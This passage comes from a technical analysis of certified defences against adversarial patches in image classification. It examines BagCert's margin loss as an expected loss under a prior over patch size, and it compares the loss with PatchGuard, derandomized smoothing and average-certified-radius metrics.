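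The left side is a hinge loss, which decreases linearly until v reaches M and is zero afterwards. It differs from BagCert's loss only by the constant M, so the two have the same gradient. Dividing the hinge loss by M gives L(V) exactly.

The hinge loss comes from support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible gap, or margin. Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, generalised the margin to many classes. *On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses* (2019) gives their loss as the larger of 0 and 1 plus the highest score among the other classes minus the true class's score. BagCert's loss has this form if each class's score is its number of votes divided by 2R. Metzen and Yatsura acknowledge the connection and call theirs a margin loss.

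The exact integral, which is flat below zero, is known as the ramp loss. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) uses this name and notes that the hinge loss is never below the ramp loss. Minimising a ramp loss is non-convex even for a linear classifier. Training a deep network is non-convex with either loss, so the hinge's practical advantage here is that it gives a nonzero gradient on misclassified images.

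The ramp does, however, have a theoretical advantage over the hinge. A consistency bound guarantees that a classifier whose training loss is close to the best achievable also has an error rate close to the best achievable. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) shows that, for losses that compare the true class with the highest-scoring other class, the ramp has a useful bound of this kind but the hinge in general does not. The hinge does have such a bound if some available classifier can label everything correctly. CIFAR-10 pictures mostly have one clear label, so the hinge's lack of a general bound is probably not a serious problem there. These results also concern ordinary errors rather than certificates.

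### The training margin in pixels

M is a share of votes, so converting it to a patch size requires the receptive field size. With 32×32 = 1,024 positions, M = 0.5 means the prior extends to patches that affect R = 0.5 × 1,024 / 2 = 256 positions. With 7×7 receptive fields, a p×p patch affects (p + 6)² positions, so the largest patch is 10×10, since (10 + 6)² = 256. The four values of M that Metzen and Yatsura tried on CIFAR-10 convert as follows.

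| Training margin M | Largest affected area R | Largest square patch within R, 7×7 receptive field | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 128 | 5×5 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 256 | 10×10 | 9.8% |
| 0.75 | 384 | 13×13 | 16.5% |
| 1.0 | 512 | 16×16 | 25% |

M equals 1 only when every position votes for the true class and none votes for the strongest rival, so the 16×16 in the last row is the limit for any network with this receptive field.

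Training with this prior does not guarantee a certificate at its largest patch size. The simple condition requires V to exceed 2A, and an image that just reaches M = 0.5 has V = 512, which is exactly 2A for 10×10 patches (A = 256). The image is therefore one vote short for 10×10 patches, though it passes for 9×9. Many images will never reach this margin.

The patch size that a given M corresponds to depends on the network's receptive field. With 13×13 receptive fields, a p×p patch affects (p + 12)² positions, so M = 0.5 covers only patches up to 4×4. Comparing two networks with different receptive fields at equal M therefore compares them under different priors over patch size in pixels.

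On ImageNet, Metzen and Yatsura used M = 0.25 with 56×56 = 3,136 positions, which gives R = 392. With 17×17 receptive fields spaced four pixels apart, this area covers patches up to about 60×60 pixels, or 7% of the image. They tested against 32×32 patches, which affect only 144 positions, so training rewarded much wider leads than the test required.

### Why good results do not confirm the prior

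BagCert's models reach 60% certified accuracy against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, about twice the best figure from interval bounds. The architecture changed along with the loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the loss's effect. Even if a controlled comparison favored this loss, that would be little evidence for the uniform prior, because a defender who knew the patch size could arrive at the same loss.

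If a defender expects only 5×5 patches, the affected area is 121, and an image fails if V ≤ 242, which is v ≤ 0.236. The resulting pass-or-fail loss has no useful gradient, so the standard approach is to minimise a smoother function that is never below it, such as a scaled hinge with M = 0.5. The hinge is 0.264 at v = 0.236, so multiplying it by 3.8 makes it at least 1 wherever the image fails. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which network minimises it, so this defender can run the same training as one who considers every area up to that of a 10×10 patch equally likely.

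In *MACER*, Zhai and colleagues wanted images to withstand changes up to one fixed radius, and penalised any shortfall with a hinge loss that starts slightly beyond it. They did not need a distribution over radii to justify this loss. Training against larger changes than those in the test is also common, and Gowal and colleagues found that it can produce models that generalise better.

A proper test of the prior would keep the architecture fixed and compare this loss with losses derived from other priors over patch size. Metzen and Yatsura leave such priors to future work and suggest them for defenders who know which patch sizes and shapes are likely.

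Any objective that averages over attack sizes also warrants caution. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) studied the average radius that a model certifies against whole-image changes. They found that this average is extremely sensitive to improvements on easy images, and that training methods that raised it made models consistently less robust on hard ones. They matched the best published average on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images and concentrating on easy ones.

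BagCert's loss is less exposed to this problem because it stops rewarding improvement on an easy image once the image reaches the training margin. Below that margin, ten extra votes reduce the loss by the same amount whether they raise an image's V from 20 to 30 or from 400 to 410. If the second gain is easier to achieve, training may well produce it first. A smaller M limits the problem because easy images stop contributing to the loss sooner.

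### Training through a step function

The votes that make up v come from a step function. When computing the gradient, BagCert replaces the slope of this function with the slope of the sigmoid s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is s(x)(1 − s(x)).

For an image below the training margin, the loss falls by 1/N for each vote the true class gains and for each vote its strongest rival loses. The gradient on the true class's score x at one position is therefore

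−(1/N) · s(x)(1 − s(x)),

and on the strongest rival's score it has the same form with a plus sign. Other classes get no gradient until one of them becomes the strongest rival. The slope peaks at 0.25 when x = 0, where the vote is about to flip, and has dropped to 0.018 by x = 4. Training therefore works mainly on undecided votes. A correct vote with x slightly above zero still gets pushed further up, which gives it some cushion.

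This substitution is a straight-through estimator. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The original version treats the step as if it were the identity function, with slope 1 everywhere. The resulting gradient is biased, and its sign may also be wrong if the network has several layers of thresholded units. The sign is right for a single layer, and BagCert has only one, at the very end.

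Bengio and colleagues also tried multiplying by the sigmoid's slope, as BagCert does, and got better results without it. Their units fired at random and controlled which parts of a network were active, so the finding may not apply to BagCert. Metzen and Yatsura do not report testing BagCert without the slope.

*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) interprets such substitutes as approximations to the true gradient of a noisy network. If we add noise from the logistic distribution to each score before the step, a score of x produces a vote with probability s(x), and the slope of that probability is exactly the one BagCert uses. BagCert's votes contain no noise, so the gradient describes a slightly different network from the one being certified. The gradient affects only training speed and quality, since the certificate is computed from the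 actual votes.

The training loss also uses those same votes, which removes a tuning step. Derandomized smoothing requires choosing a voting threshold on held-out data after training. BagCert fixes the threshold at zero, and, as Metzen and Yatsura point out, training adjusts the scores around it.

The step trains reliably without special tuning, which justifies using it, but the evidence that it is better than the alternatives is fairly weak. Four of the five sigmoid networks in the comparison collapsed, but the fifth nearly matched the step. The comparison stopped after 75 epochs, whereas the main CIFAR-10 runs lasted 350, and Metzen and Yatsura allow that more tuning might rescue the networks that collapsed. The collapse is a little puzzling because, below the training margin, a sigmoid output has the same gradient formula as the step with its substitute slope. The two networks can differ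 only in which rival class is strongest and in when an image reaches the margin.

### The one-hot penalty on ImageNet

On CIFAR-10 the margin loss was enough. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, training settled early into a useless solution where the votes were almost the same for every class and position. Metzen and Yatsura prevented this with an extra term. Let S_k be the share of positions that vote for class k. The one-hot penalty is

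(second-highest S) − (highest S),

which lies between −1 and 0 and reaches −1 when one class has every vote and the others have none. The total loss is −min(v, M) plus σ times this penalty, with σ = 0 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 1 on ImageNet. The penalty ignores the label. It rewards a clear winner even if the winner is wrong.

The hinge's treatment of negative margins probably explains part of the collapse. If all classes tie, v is 0 and so is the loss −min(v, M). If the correct class instead leads by 0.2 when the network is right and trails by 0.2 when it is wrong, the average loss is above zero whenever the network is right less than half the time, so a tie would give a lower loss. An untrained network choosing among 1,000 classes is almost always wrong. The exact integral would not penalise a wrong guess more than a tie, but it would also give wrong guesses no gradient. Training with ten classes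 starts with the same problem, so having more classes must make the problem harder to escape rather than create it.

With σ = 1, when the classifier is wrong and the true class comes second, the margin loss adds the winner's lead and the penalty subtracts the same amount. The total is zero, the same as for a tie, so committing to an answer no longer increases the loss in this case, but such an image also gives no gradient. If the true class is third or lower, the total equals the runner-up's share minus the true class's share, and training pushes the true class up towards second place.

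For correctly classified images below the training margin M, both the margin loss and the penalty decrease as the lead grows, so the slope is double that of the margin loss alone. Above M, the margin loss is flat, but the penalty keeps decreasing until v = 1. On ImageNet, a larger lead therefore still lowers the loss beyond M. The uniform prior up to R describes the loss exactly only in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and there only for images with V of at least zero.

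## How margin-trained models perform across patch sizes and shapes

In their 2021 experiments with BagCert, Metzen and Yatsura trained CIFAR-10 networks with receptive fields from 5×5 to 13×13 pixels and training margins M from 0.25 to 1. The networks had the same depth and width, and differed only in how many layers used 3×3 rather than 1×1 convolutions. On ImageNet they tried receptive fields of 17, 25 and 29 pixels, all with M = 0.25.

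The strongest CIFAR-10 model had 7×7 receptive fields and M = 0.5. Its clean accuracy was 86%, and it certified 60% of test images against 5×5 patches (2.4% of the image). The best ImageNet model, with 17×17 receptive fields, certified 22.9% of images against 32×32 patches (2% of the image) with the sharper condition and 18.9% with the simple one.

The training loss may explain less of BagCert's CIFAR-10 result than it seems to. Under the simple condition, BagCert and derandomized smoothing with square blocks offer almost the same combinations of clean and certified accuracy. Metzen and Yatsura found this surprising because the two methods have such different networks and training, and they suggest that both are close to the best the simple condition allows. The sharper condition adds about three percentage points, but it would also work on block votes. BagCert's main advantage over block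 smoothing at this patch size is therefore speed, since it certifies the test set in 43 seconds rather than 788.

### One model at every square size

In a second experiment, more relevant to a defender who doesn't know the patch size, Metzen and Yatsura certified each trained model against square patches of many sizes without retraining it. The model with 7×7 receptive fields and M = 0.5 was close to the best at every size. It certified 72.9% of images against 2×2 patches (0.4% of the image) and a non-trivial share of images against 10×10 patches (9.8% of the image).

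"Close to the best" here means compared with other BagCert models and a few published baselines. Metzen and Yatsura did not train a separate model for each known patch size, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy a defender loses by not knowing the size. It does suggest that the upper end of the uniform prior needn't be exactly right, because the model trained with M = 0.5, whose prior ends at 10×10 patches, did nearly as well as any other on much smaller patches.

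Good results over many patch sizes don't require a prior, however. Levine and Feizi trained their column classifier without a patch size in the loss, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained high for patches up to 9×9 (7.9% of the image). Much of the coverage across sizes seems to come from counting votes. BagCert does have a higher maximum patch size. Under V > 2A, columns four pixels wide cannot certify squares larger than 12×12, whereas the limit with 7×7 receptive fields is 16×16.

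### The effect of the receptive field and the training margin

The table shows how quickly a larger receptive field raises the lead that a CIFAR-10 image must exceed under the simple condition. It gives this lead as a share of all 1,024 positions.

| Receptive field | 2×2 patch (0.4% of image) | 5×5 patch (2.4%) | 10×10 patch (9.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 7.0% | 15.8% | 38.3% |
| 7×7 | 12.5% | 23.6% | 50.0% |
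| 9×9 | 19.5% | 33.0% | 63.3% |
| 11×11 | 28.1% | 43.9% | 78.1% |
| 13×13 | 38.3% | 56.4% | 94.5% |

With 13×13 receptive fields, only a nearly unanimous vote can certify an image against a 10×10 patch.

Experiments in *PatchGuard* show that the best receptive field can depend on the patch size. The experiments used BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 with many of its 3×3 convolutions replaced by 1×1 convolutions, on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 192×192. At this scale, receptive fields of 33, 17 and 9 pixels correspond to about 5.5, 2.8 and 1.5 pixels of the original image. Against 2×2 patches, the three networks certified 61.0%, 63.8% and 62.4% of images. Against 8×8 patches (6.2% of the image), they certified 20.6%, 26.8% and 37.5%. The smallest receptive field did best against the large patches, but its clean accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 87.9% for the largest. Choosing a receptive field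 therefore means partly guessing the patch size, even for a defence that never uses p when it classifies an image. Metzen and Yatsura found one setting that worked well throughout, but this may not hold for other networks.

Smaller values of M generally gave BagCert higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, probably because easy images stop influencing training sooner, so training can focus on the images the network still gets wrong. A small M should make it harder to certify against large patches, which requires margins larger than the loss encourages.

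### Rectangles of 24 pixels

Metzen and Yatsura also certified the CIFAR-10 models against every rectangle of 24 pixels (2.3% of the image), from 24×1 strips to 6×4 blocks, in both orientations. The model with 7×7 receptive fields and M = 0.5 certified at least 40% of images for each shape, including the wide ones on which column smoothing fails.

In this model, a 24×1 strip affects 210 positions, more than an 8×8 square (196) and fewer than a 9×9 square (225). The training prior extends to 256 positions, so it includes the strip, although the loss does not depend on shape.

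The 40% figure applies to one shape at a time. An attacker who can choose the shape for each image is stronger, because an image may pass the sharper condition for a tall strip and fail it for a wide one. This cannot happen under the simple condition, because both strips affect 210 positions, more than any other 24-pixel rectangle. An image that passes for either strip therefore passes for every 24-pixel rectangle.

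*PatchGuard* also reports fairly even results across shapes. For nine rectangles covering 4.2% to 4.6% of an ImageNet image, certified accuracy ranged from 11.7% to 15.3%. But the defence used a mask fitted to each rectangle, so the defender had to know the shape in advance, whereas BagCert used the same model for all the shapes.

### Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard

Two other defences use networks with small receptive fields but keep graded scores instead of yes-or-no votes. Clipped BagNet replaces each local score u with tanh(0.05u − 1), which lies between −1 and 1, and sums the results. At each of the A affected positions, a patch can push the true class down to almost −1 and a rival up to almost 1, so an image is certified if the true class's total lead at the unaffected positions is greater than 2A.

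The clipping stops a single position from deciding the result, but it still favours the attacker. Suppose the true class scores 20 at an ordinary position and a rival class scores 0. After clipping, the scores are 0 and −0.76, so the true class leads by 0.76. The attacker can give the rival a lead of almost 2 at each affected position, so it takes nearly three ordinary positions to offset one affected position. With yes-or-no votes, it takes only one position where the true class gets a vote and the rival doesn't. This probably helps explain why Clipped BagNet does so badly against larger patches.

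For each class, PatchGuard sets negative scores to zero, then masks the window of positions with the highest total score. The window is as large as the region that the assumed patch can affect.

Suppose a rival class has t points outside the patch's region and the attacker gives it e points inside. If PatchGuard removes that region, the rival is left with t. If PatchGuard removes a different window, that window must contain at least e of the rival's points, so the rival is left with at most t. The true class can lose its points in the patch's region and then those in its best remaining window. If its remaining score still exceeds every rival's t for every possible patch location, the image has a certificate.

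*PatchGuard* also compares models of the same architecture with and without training for certification, a controlled test that the BagCert experiments lack. Additional training that masked out the window with the strongest evidence for the true class raised certified accuracy from 31.7% to 47.3% on CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, and from 13.3% to 26.0% on ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image.

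Xiang and colleagues compare the defences in their PatchCleanser paper. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at each patch size, all in percent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | 2×2 patch (0.4% of image) | 5×5 patch (2.4%) | ImageNet clean | 1% of image | 2% of image | 3% of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagCert | 86.0 | 72.9 | 60.0 | 45.3 | 27.8 | 22.7 | 18.0 |
| Derandomized smoothing, columns | 83.9 | 68.9 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
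| Clipped BagNet | 84.2 | 44.2 | 9.3 | 49.5 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 83.9–84.5 | 63.8 | 47.3 | 54.1–55.1 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| PatchGuard with columns | 84.6–84.7 | 69.2 | 57.7 | 43.0–44.1 | 19.7 | 15.7 | 12.5 |

BagCert has the best results on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, PatchGuard with BagNet has higher clean and certified accuracy than BagCert at all three patch sizes. Metzen and Yatsura reported that BagCert had higher certified accuracy than every baseline on ImageNet, probably because they compared it with an earlier version of PatchGuard.

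The PatchGuard rows are too favourable if the patch size is unknown, though, because each figure uses a mask built for the patch size being tested. On CIFAR-10, PatchGuard with BagNet and a mask built for 8×8 patches certifies 52.8% of images against 2×2 patches and 41.7% against 5×5 patches. With that mask, BagCert's lead at 5×5 grows from 13 to 18 percentage points. On ImageNet, a PatchGuard mask built for patches covering 3% of the image certifies at least 19.7% of images at the smaller sizes too, and probably more. So it is unclear which defence would certify more images against patches covering 1% if the defender had to prepare for 3%.

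### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Metzen and Yatsura attacked their CIFAR-10 models with 5×5 patches to see how conservative BagCert's certificates are. For each image, they chose the patch location and rival class for which the worst-case lead was smallest. They then adjusted the patch's pixels in 100 small steps, each in the direction that increased the training loss.

Models with higher clean accuracy also had higher accuracy under attack, while certified accuracy was a much poorer predictor of accuracy under attack. The models that did best under attack had slightly larger receptive fields than those with the highest certified accuracy.

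This is probably because the certificate counts every affected vote as lost, including those near the boundary that are hard to flip. *PatchGuard* explains this difficulty by counting the paths from each pixel to an output. In one dimension, with two layers of three-pixel convolutions, the central pixel reaches the output by three paths and each outermost pixel by one. With three layers, the ratio is seven to one.

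Larger receptive fields have more of these marginal overlaps. A 5×5 patch always covers the centres of 25 receptive fields. These are 31% of the 81 affected positions with 5×5 receptive fields, but only 9% of 289 with 13×13 receptive fields. As receptive fields get larger, the number of votes that the certificate counts as lost grows much faster than the number an attacker can easily change.

The attack may exaggerate this effect. It tries only one of 784 locations per image, chosen by assuming that every affected vote will flip. That assumption is least accurate for large receptive fields, so a wider search might find more errors in those models. Levine and Feizi used a more thorough search to attack column smoothing, with 80 random starts of 150 steps each on 500 images, and accuracy stayed above the certified level, as the proof guarantees.

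### Weak results on ImageNet and the lack of replication

BagCert's clean accuracy of 45.3% on ImageNet is too low for most uses, and PatchCleanser certifies more images than BagCert classifies correctly. BagCert's vote leads are also small. Against 32×32 patches, the simple condition requires a lead of more than 9.2% of the positions. Only 18.9% of images pass, so more than half of the correctly classified images have leads of 9.2% or less. Much wider leads would still have reduced the training loss, so the cap on the loss is probably not why the leads are small.

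Small receptive fields don't fully explain the low accuracy either. In *PatchCURE*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a BagNet with the same 17×17 receptive fields, but used a newer training recipe and replaced the vote count with a masking procedure. It reached 65.4% clean accuracy and 44.1% certified accuracy for patches covering 2% of the image. Because the network, training and inference all differ from BagCert's, the result doesn't show whether the margin loss caused the low accuracy.

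Independent tests of the loss are hard to find. Xiang and colleagues report in the PatchCleanser paper that BagCert's source code was unavailable and that its authors supplied the figures privately. This may be why the PatchCleanser table has 22.7% where the BagCert paper has 22.9%. The PatchCURE comparison repeats these accuracies, and the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) repeats the original timings.

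No one appears to have published a replication of BagCert's training or a later defence that reuses its loss. Research has since moved to vision transformers. In their 2026 work on MRCert, Zhou and colleagues compared against PatchCURE and a newer voting defence as the state of the art, both built on the same transformer. No one has yet tested whether the margin loss would improve such a network.

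## How other priors over patch size change the loss

BagCert's loss comes from one particular prior, which makes every affected area from 0 to R equally likely. The same calculation works for any other prior. Let F(a) be the probability that the patch affects fewer than a voting positions. Under the simple condition V > 2A, an image with vote margin V has a certificate whenever A is below V/2. This happens with probability F(V/2), so the expected loss is

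L(V) = 1 − F(V/2).

F is the cumulative distribution of the affected area, defined here with "fewer than a" instead of the usual "at most a". The difference matters only if the prior assigns positive probability to a single exact area. A tie, V = 2A, counts as a failure.

If the prior has a density f, one extra vote of margin lowers the loss by about f(V/2)/2. The training gradient with respect to the margin is therefore largest for images whose current limit lies where the prior is densest, and zero for images whose limit lies where the prior has no probability.

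### Steps, staircases and curves

A defender who is certain of one patch size gets back the pass-or-fail loss, a single step with no gradient on either side.

If the prior covers several patch sizes, the loss is a step function of V with one step per size. For example, if 2×2, 5×5 and 10×10 patches have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the receptive fields are 7×7, the loss is 1 up to V = 128, 0.5 up to 242, 0.2 up to 512 and zero above that. The loss is still flat between steps. One remedy is to replace each step with a hinge that never falls below it, then add the hinges, weighted by the prior. The sum has a gradient everywhere below the last step and is steepest for images that fail at every size. However, it is only an upper bound on the expected loss, so the network no longer trains on exactly the defender's prior.

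The uniform prior over area gives a loss that falls in a straight line. A density that falls with area gives a convex loss, which is steep at first and then flattens. If the density falls linearly to zero at R, the loss is (1 − V/(2R))² up to V = 2R, which is the squared hinge. With R = 256, the first votes count twice as much as under the uniform prior, votes around V = 256 count the same, and votes near 512 count for almost nothing. An exponential prior with mean area m gives exp(−V/(2m)), which never reaches zero, so it has no training margin.

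Conversely, any loss that equals 1 at V = 0 and falls towards 0 as V grows, without ever rising, is the expected loss for some prior over A, even if its designer did not have patch sizes in mind.

BagCert gives misclassified images a gradient by extending its linear loss below V = 0. The same extension works for densities that decrease with A, but not for a prior that allows only sizes that real patches can have. With 7×7 receptive fields, even a single-pixel patch affects 49 positions, so such a prior has no probability near A = 0. Its loss is flat there, and extending it below V = 0 gives misclassified images no gradient. Training would need a separate term for these images, like the cross-entropy term that Zhai and colleagues use in MACER.

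### "Uniform" depends on the unit

A defender who has no idea of the patch size might use a uniform prior, but must choose which quantity it is uniform over. With 7×7 receptive fields, certifying against square patches with sides from 1 to 10 pixels requires margins above 98, 128, 162, 200, 242, 288, 338, 392, 450 and 512, respectively. If all ten side lengths are equally likely, an image with margin V = 100 is certified for one size and has a loss of 0.9. An image with V = 250 is certified for five sizes and has a loss of 0.5, and one with V = 500 is certified for nine and has a loss of 0.1.

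The defender could also assume that the number of pixels covered is uniformly distributed from 0 to 100. A patch then fits inside a p×p square with probability p²/100. The table compares these choices with BagCert's prior and with the falling density.

| Prior | Earned at V = 100 | Earned at V = 250 | Earned at V = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in affected area, 0 to 256 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
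| Uniform in side length, 1 to 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Uniform in pixels covered, 0 to 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Falling density in affected area, zero at 256 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The first three rows all use a "uniform" prior that ends at 10×10 patches (9.8% of a 32×32 image), but an image with V = 100 gets twenty times as much credit in the first row as in the third.

The priors also favour different images. Raising an image's certified patch size from 1×1 to 2×2 takes 30 more votes, and raising it from 9×9 to 10×10 takes 62. If every side length is equally likely, each of these gains is worth 0.1, so a vote is worth about twice as much on the harder image, the one at 1×1. If every pixel count is equally likely, the first gain is worth 0.03 and the second 0.19, so a vote is worth about three times as much on the easier image. Under BagCert's prior, every vote below the training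 margin is worth the same.

BagCert's prior also puts about 19% of its probability (49/256) on areas smaller than any patch can affect. An image with V = 98 therefore scores 0.19 even though it fails the simple condition for a one-pixel patch. This is hard to defend as a belief about attackers, but it means the loss rewards improvement on images that are barely classified correctly. If we assign each area to the smallest square patch that affects at least that many positions, the prior gives 19% to 1×1 patches, 6% to 2×2, and then gradually more, up to 12% for 10×10.

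### The prior-weighted average of the curve

The loss has a counterpart in evaluation. Let w(p) be the prior probability of patch size p, and let C_i(p) be 1 if the defended model classifies image i correctly and has a certificate for it at size p, and 0 otherwise. With n test images, certified accuracy c(p) is the average of C_i(p) over the images. Then

Σ_p w(p) c(p) = Σ_p w(p) (1/n) Σ_i C_i(p) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_p w(p) C_i(p).

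The left side is the certified-accuracy curve averaged with the prior's weights. The inner sum on the right is the probability that image i has a certificate against a patch drawn from the prior, so the whole expression is expected certified accuracy. The proof only swaps the order of two finite sums, and it holds for both the simple and the sharper condition. It assumes that the patch size is independent of the image.

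Because certificates are nested, the inner sum is the prior's total probability up to the image's largest certified size. In the five-image example from the introduction, model A beat model B by 38% to 30% when all sizes from 1 to 10 were equally likely. If a defender instead gives size 5 a probability of 80% and size 9 a probability of 20%, the same two models get 36% and 48%, respectively.

### Average certified radius

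Research on attacks that change every pixel slightly has long used such an average, with the size of the change, or radius, in place of patch size. In randomized smoothing, a popular defence against these attacks, the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If a share p_A of the copies get that label, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. The average certified radius is the mean of these radii over the test set, with misclassified images counting as zero.

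Zhai and colleagues introduced the average certified radius because two models are hard to compare when their curves cross. They note that it equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. It therefore amounts to a uniform prior over radii, except that the area is not divided by the range. Their training method, MACER, aims to increase this average by raising the certified radii of correctly classified images. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, MACER averaged 0.556, compared with 0.538 for a smoothed model trained on attacked images. But at radius 0.75, the model trained on attacked images certified 47% of images and MACER certified 43%, so a defender who expected large changes would have preferred the former despite its lower average.

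Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, cap each image's radius at a maximum, average the capped radii and divide by that maximum. The result equals expected certified accuracy under a uniform prior from zero to the cap. Their method, ACERT, uses the interval bounds described earlier to find the radius at which an image's guaranteed lead reaches zero, then trains the network on that image at that radius. Raising the lead there increases the largest radius that can be certified. The search usually takes two to four rounds, and a training step takes about 3.3 times as long as in FastIBP, the fixed-radius method they compare it with. Vote counting would make the search unnecessary, since V gives the largest certified size directly.

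### The case against the average

Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using average certified radius for randomized smoothing, partly because of the shape of Φ⁻¹. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0, the same gain as raising a radius from zero to 0.76. Training to maximize the average will therefore favor images whose p_A is already close to 1. In their gradient measurements, images with p_A above 0.5 had gradients 0.45 times as large as the others under ordinary noise training, but 4.3 times as large under the method with the best previous average.

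Compared with ordinary noise training at σ = 0.5, their own deliberately lopsided training raised the average from 0.562 to 0.760 but lowered certified accuracy at radius zero from 68.7% to 59.3%.

They also prove that a classifier which always gives the same answer can reach any average radius, given enough noisy copies per image. In their example, the dataset has two equally common classes. The constant classifier is right on half the images, with p_A = 1, and a second classifier is right on all of them, with p_A = 0.9. With 200 copies per image, the constant classifier has the larger average radius, 0.913 compared with 0.909.

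### Whether the training margin protects hard images

The two-class example does not carry over to patches, because no image can have a margin above 1,024 and the reward is therefore limited. If 90% of a classifier's 1,024 positions vote for the right class and the rest for the wrong one, V is about 819. Under BagCert's prior with R = 256, this classifier's reward is 1 on every image, while the constant classifier's averages 0.5. Even with the prior extended to R = 512, where the cap has no effect, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.5.

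The steep rise near perfection also disappears. Moving about nine positions (0.9%) from the rival to the true class raises V by 18, which reduces the loss by 0.035 for any image that stays below the cap.

A milder form of the problem remains at ordinary margins. Suppose model C has V = 520 on half its images and narrowly misclassifies the rest, while model D has V = 240 on every image. D classifies every clean image correctly and, under the simple condition, certifies all of them against 4×4 patches (1.6% of the image). Yet with R = 256, C averages 0.50 and D averages 0.47. With R = 128 (M = 0.25), C still averages 0.50 but D averages 0.94. So the cap limits the problem if it is low enough.

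BagCert also penalizes negative margins, so D has a lower loss than C when training with R = 256 if the correct class trails by more than 32 votes on average in the images C misclassifies. Average certified radius has no such penalty, because it counts every misclassified image as zero, regardless of margin.

A cap on the rewarded radius can be too high to matter, as in MACER. Zhai and colleagues stop rewarding an image at a radius of 4σ, mainly to keep the gradients from exploding. Sun and colleagues calculate that no certificate can exceed about 3.8σ with the usual 100,000 noisy copies, so MACER still rewards increases in radius that can't be certified. In their tests at σ = 0.5, MACER had a higher average radius than ordinary noise training but classified fewer images correctly (64.7% against 68.7%).

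BagCert caps the margin at M = 0.5, half the largest possible value, which is a real restriction. The higher clean accuracy at smaller M is only indirect evidence that the cap protects hard images. Metzen and Yatsura did not publish the distribution of V, which would show whether training had increased large leads at the expense of small ones.

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius. The equivalent for patches is the full curve of certified accuracy against patch size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing average radii only between models tuned to the same clean accuracy. That would also make sense for averages over patch sizes, because a model could otherwise raise its average by giving up clean accuracy.

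### Averaging over sizes or preparing for the largest

An attacker who can choose any patch size up to 10×10 loses nothing by choosing 10×10, because a larger patch can reproduce any smaller one. The right prior against this attacker therefore puts all its probability on 10×10. Expected certified accuracy is then certified accuracy at 10×10, which is the lowest value for any size in that range, so an average over sizes 1 to 10 is at least as high. Under the simple condition, model C certifies half its images against this attacker, and model D certifies none.

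Attackers gain from larger patches, as *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) illustrates with tests on a person detector. With an uncertified defence called FNC, the detector's average precision stayed above 53% against every patch of the usual size. As the patches grew, average precision fell quickly against those designed with FNC in mind but stayed above 60% against the others. A defender who had averaged over the patch sizes in earlier papers would have been too optimistic.

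A spread-out prior makes more sense when something other than the attacker's preference, such as distance, determines the patch size. Suppose a car's camera takes pictures at equal intervals as a sticker on a sign grows from 1 to 10 pixels across. The sticker's width is inversely proportional to distance, so it is at most 5 pixels for 89% of the approach. A prior based on counting frames would give large patches little weight, but the last 11% may include the frames on which the car has to act. If the system first crops the sign and enlarges it to a fixed size, the sticker's width in the classifier's input hardly changes with distance.

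Training only for the largest size can lower clean accuracy. Nurlanov and colleagues compared ACERT with FastIBP, which trains every image at the largest radius after a warm-up. On CIFAR-10, ACERT raised clean accuracy from 48.9% to 62.2% and the normalised average radius from 41.2% to 41.8%. Much of that gain did not require radii for individual images, though. Mixing ordinary cross-entropy into FastIBP's loss gave a clean accuracy of 62.8% and a normalised average radius of 40.7%.

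The evidence on patches themselves comes from other kinds of defence. *PBCAT* (2025), which trains object detectors on attacked images, reports that doubling the size of the training patch made the detector significantly less robust to various attacks, while training only on small patches left it weak against large printed textures. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a certified masking defence for images with several labels, reports that clean average precision is 85.7% at the smallest assumed patch size and 70.0% at the largest, which covers 32% of the image. Certified precision at that largest size is close to zero.

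One reasonable compromise is to require a minimum certified accuracy at the largest credible patch size, then use the prior to choose among the models that meet it.

### Evidence on the size of real patches

Photographs of printed patches could provide evidence for a prior over patch size. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) had 20 volunteers photograph 60 printed patches, all 10 inches across, in public places. The patch generally covers about 2% of the photograph. It covers less than 10% in 947 of the 1,011 photographs, between 10% and 20% in 47, and more than 20% in 17.

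Scaled to a 32×32 image, 94% of these patches would be no larger than about 10×10, which is where BagCert's prior ends for M = 0.5. The measurements are rough because Braunegg and colleagues computed areas from bounding boxes, which overstate the area of a circular patch by about a quarter. *Segment and Complete* (2021) added pixel-level outlines to the same photographs, so exact areas are now available.

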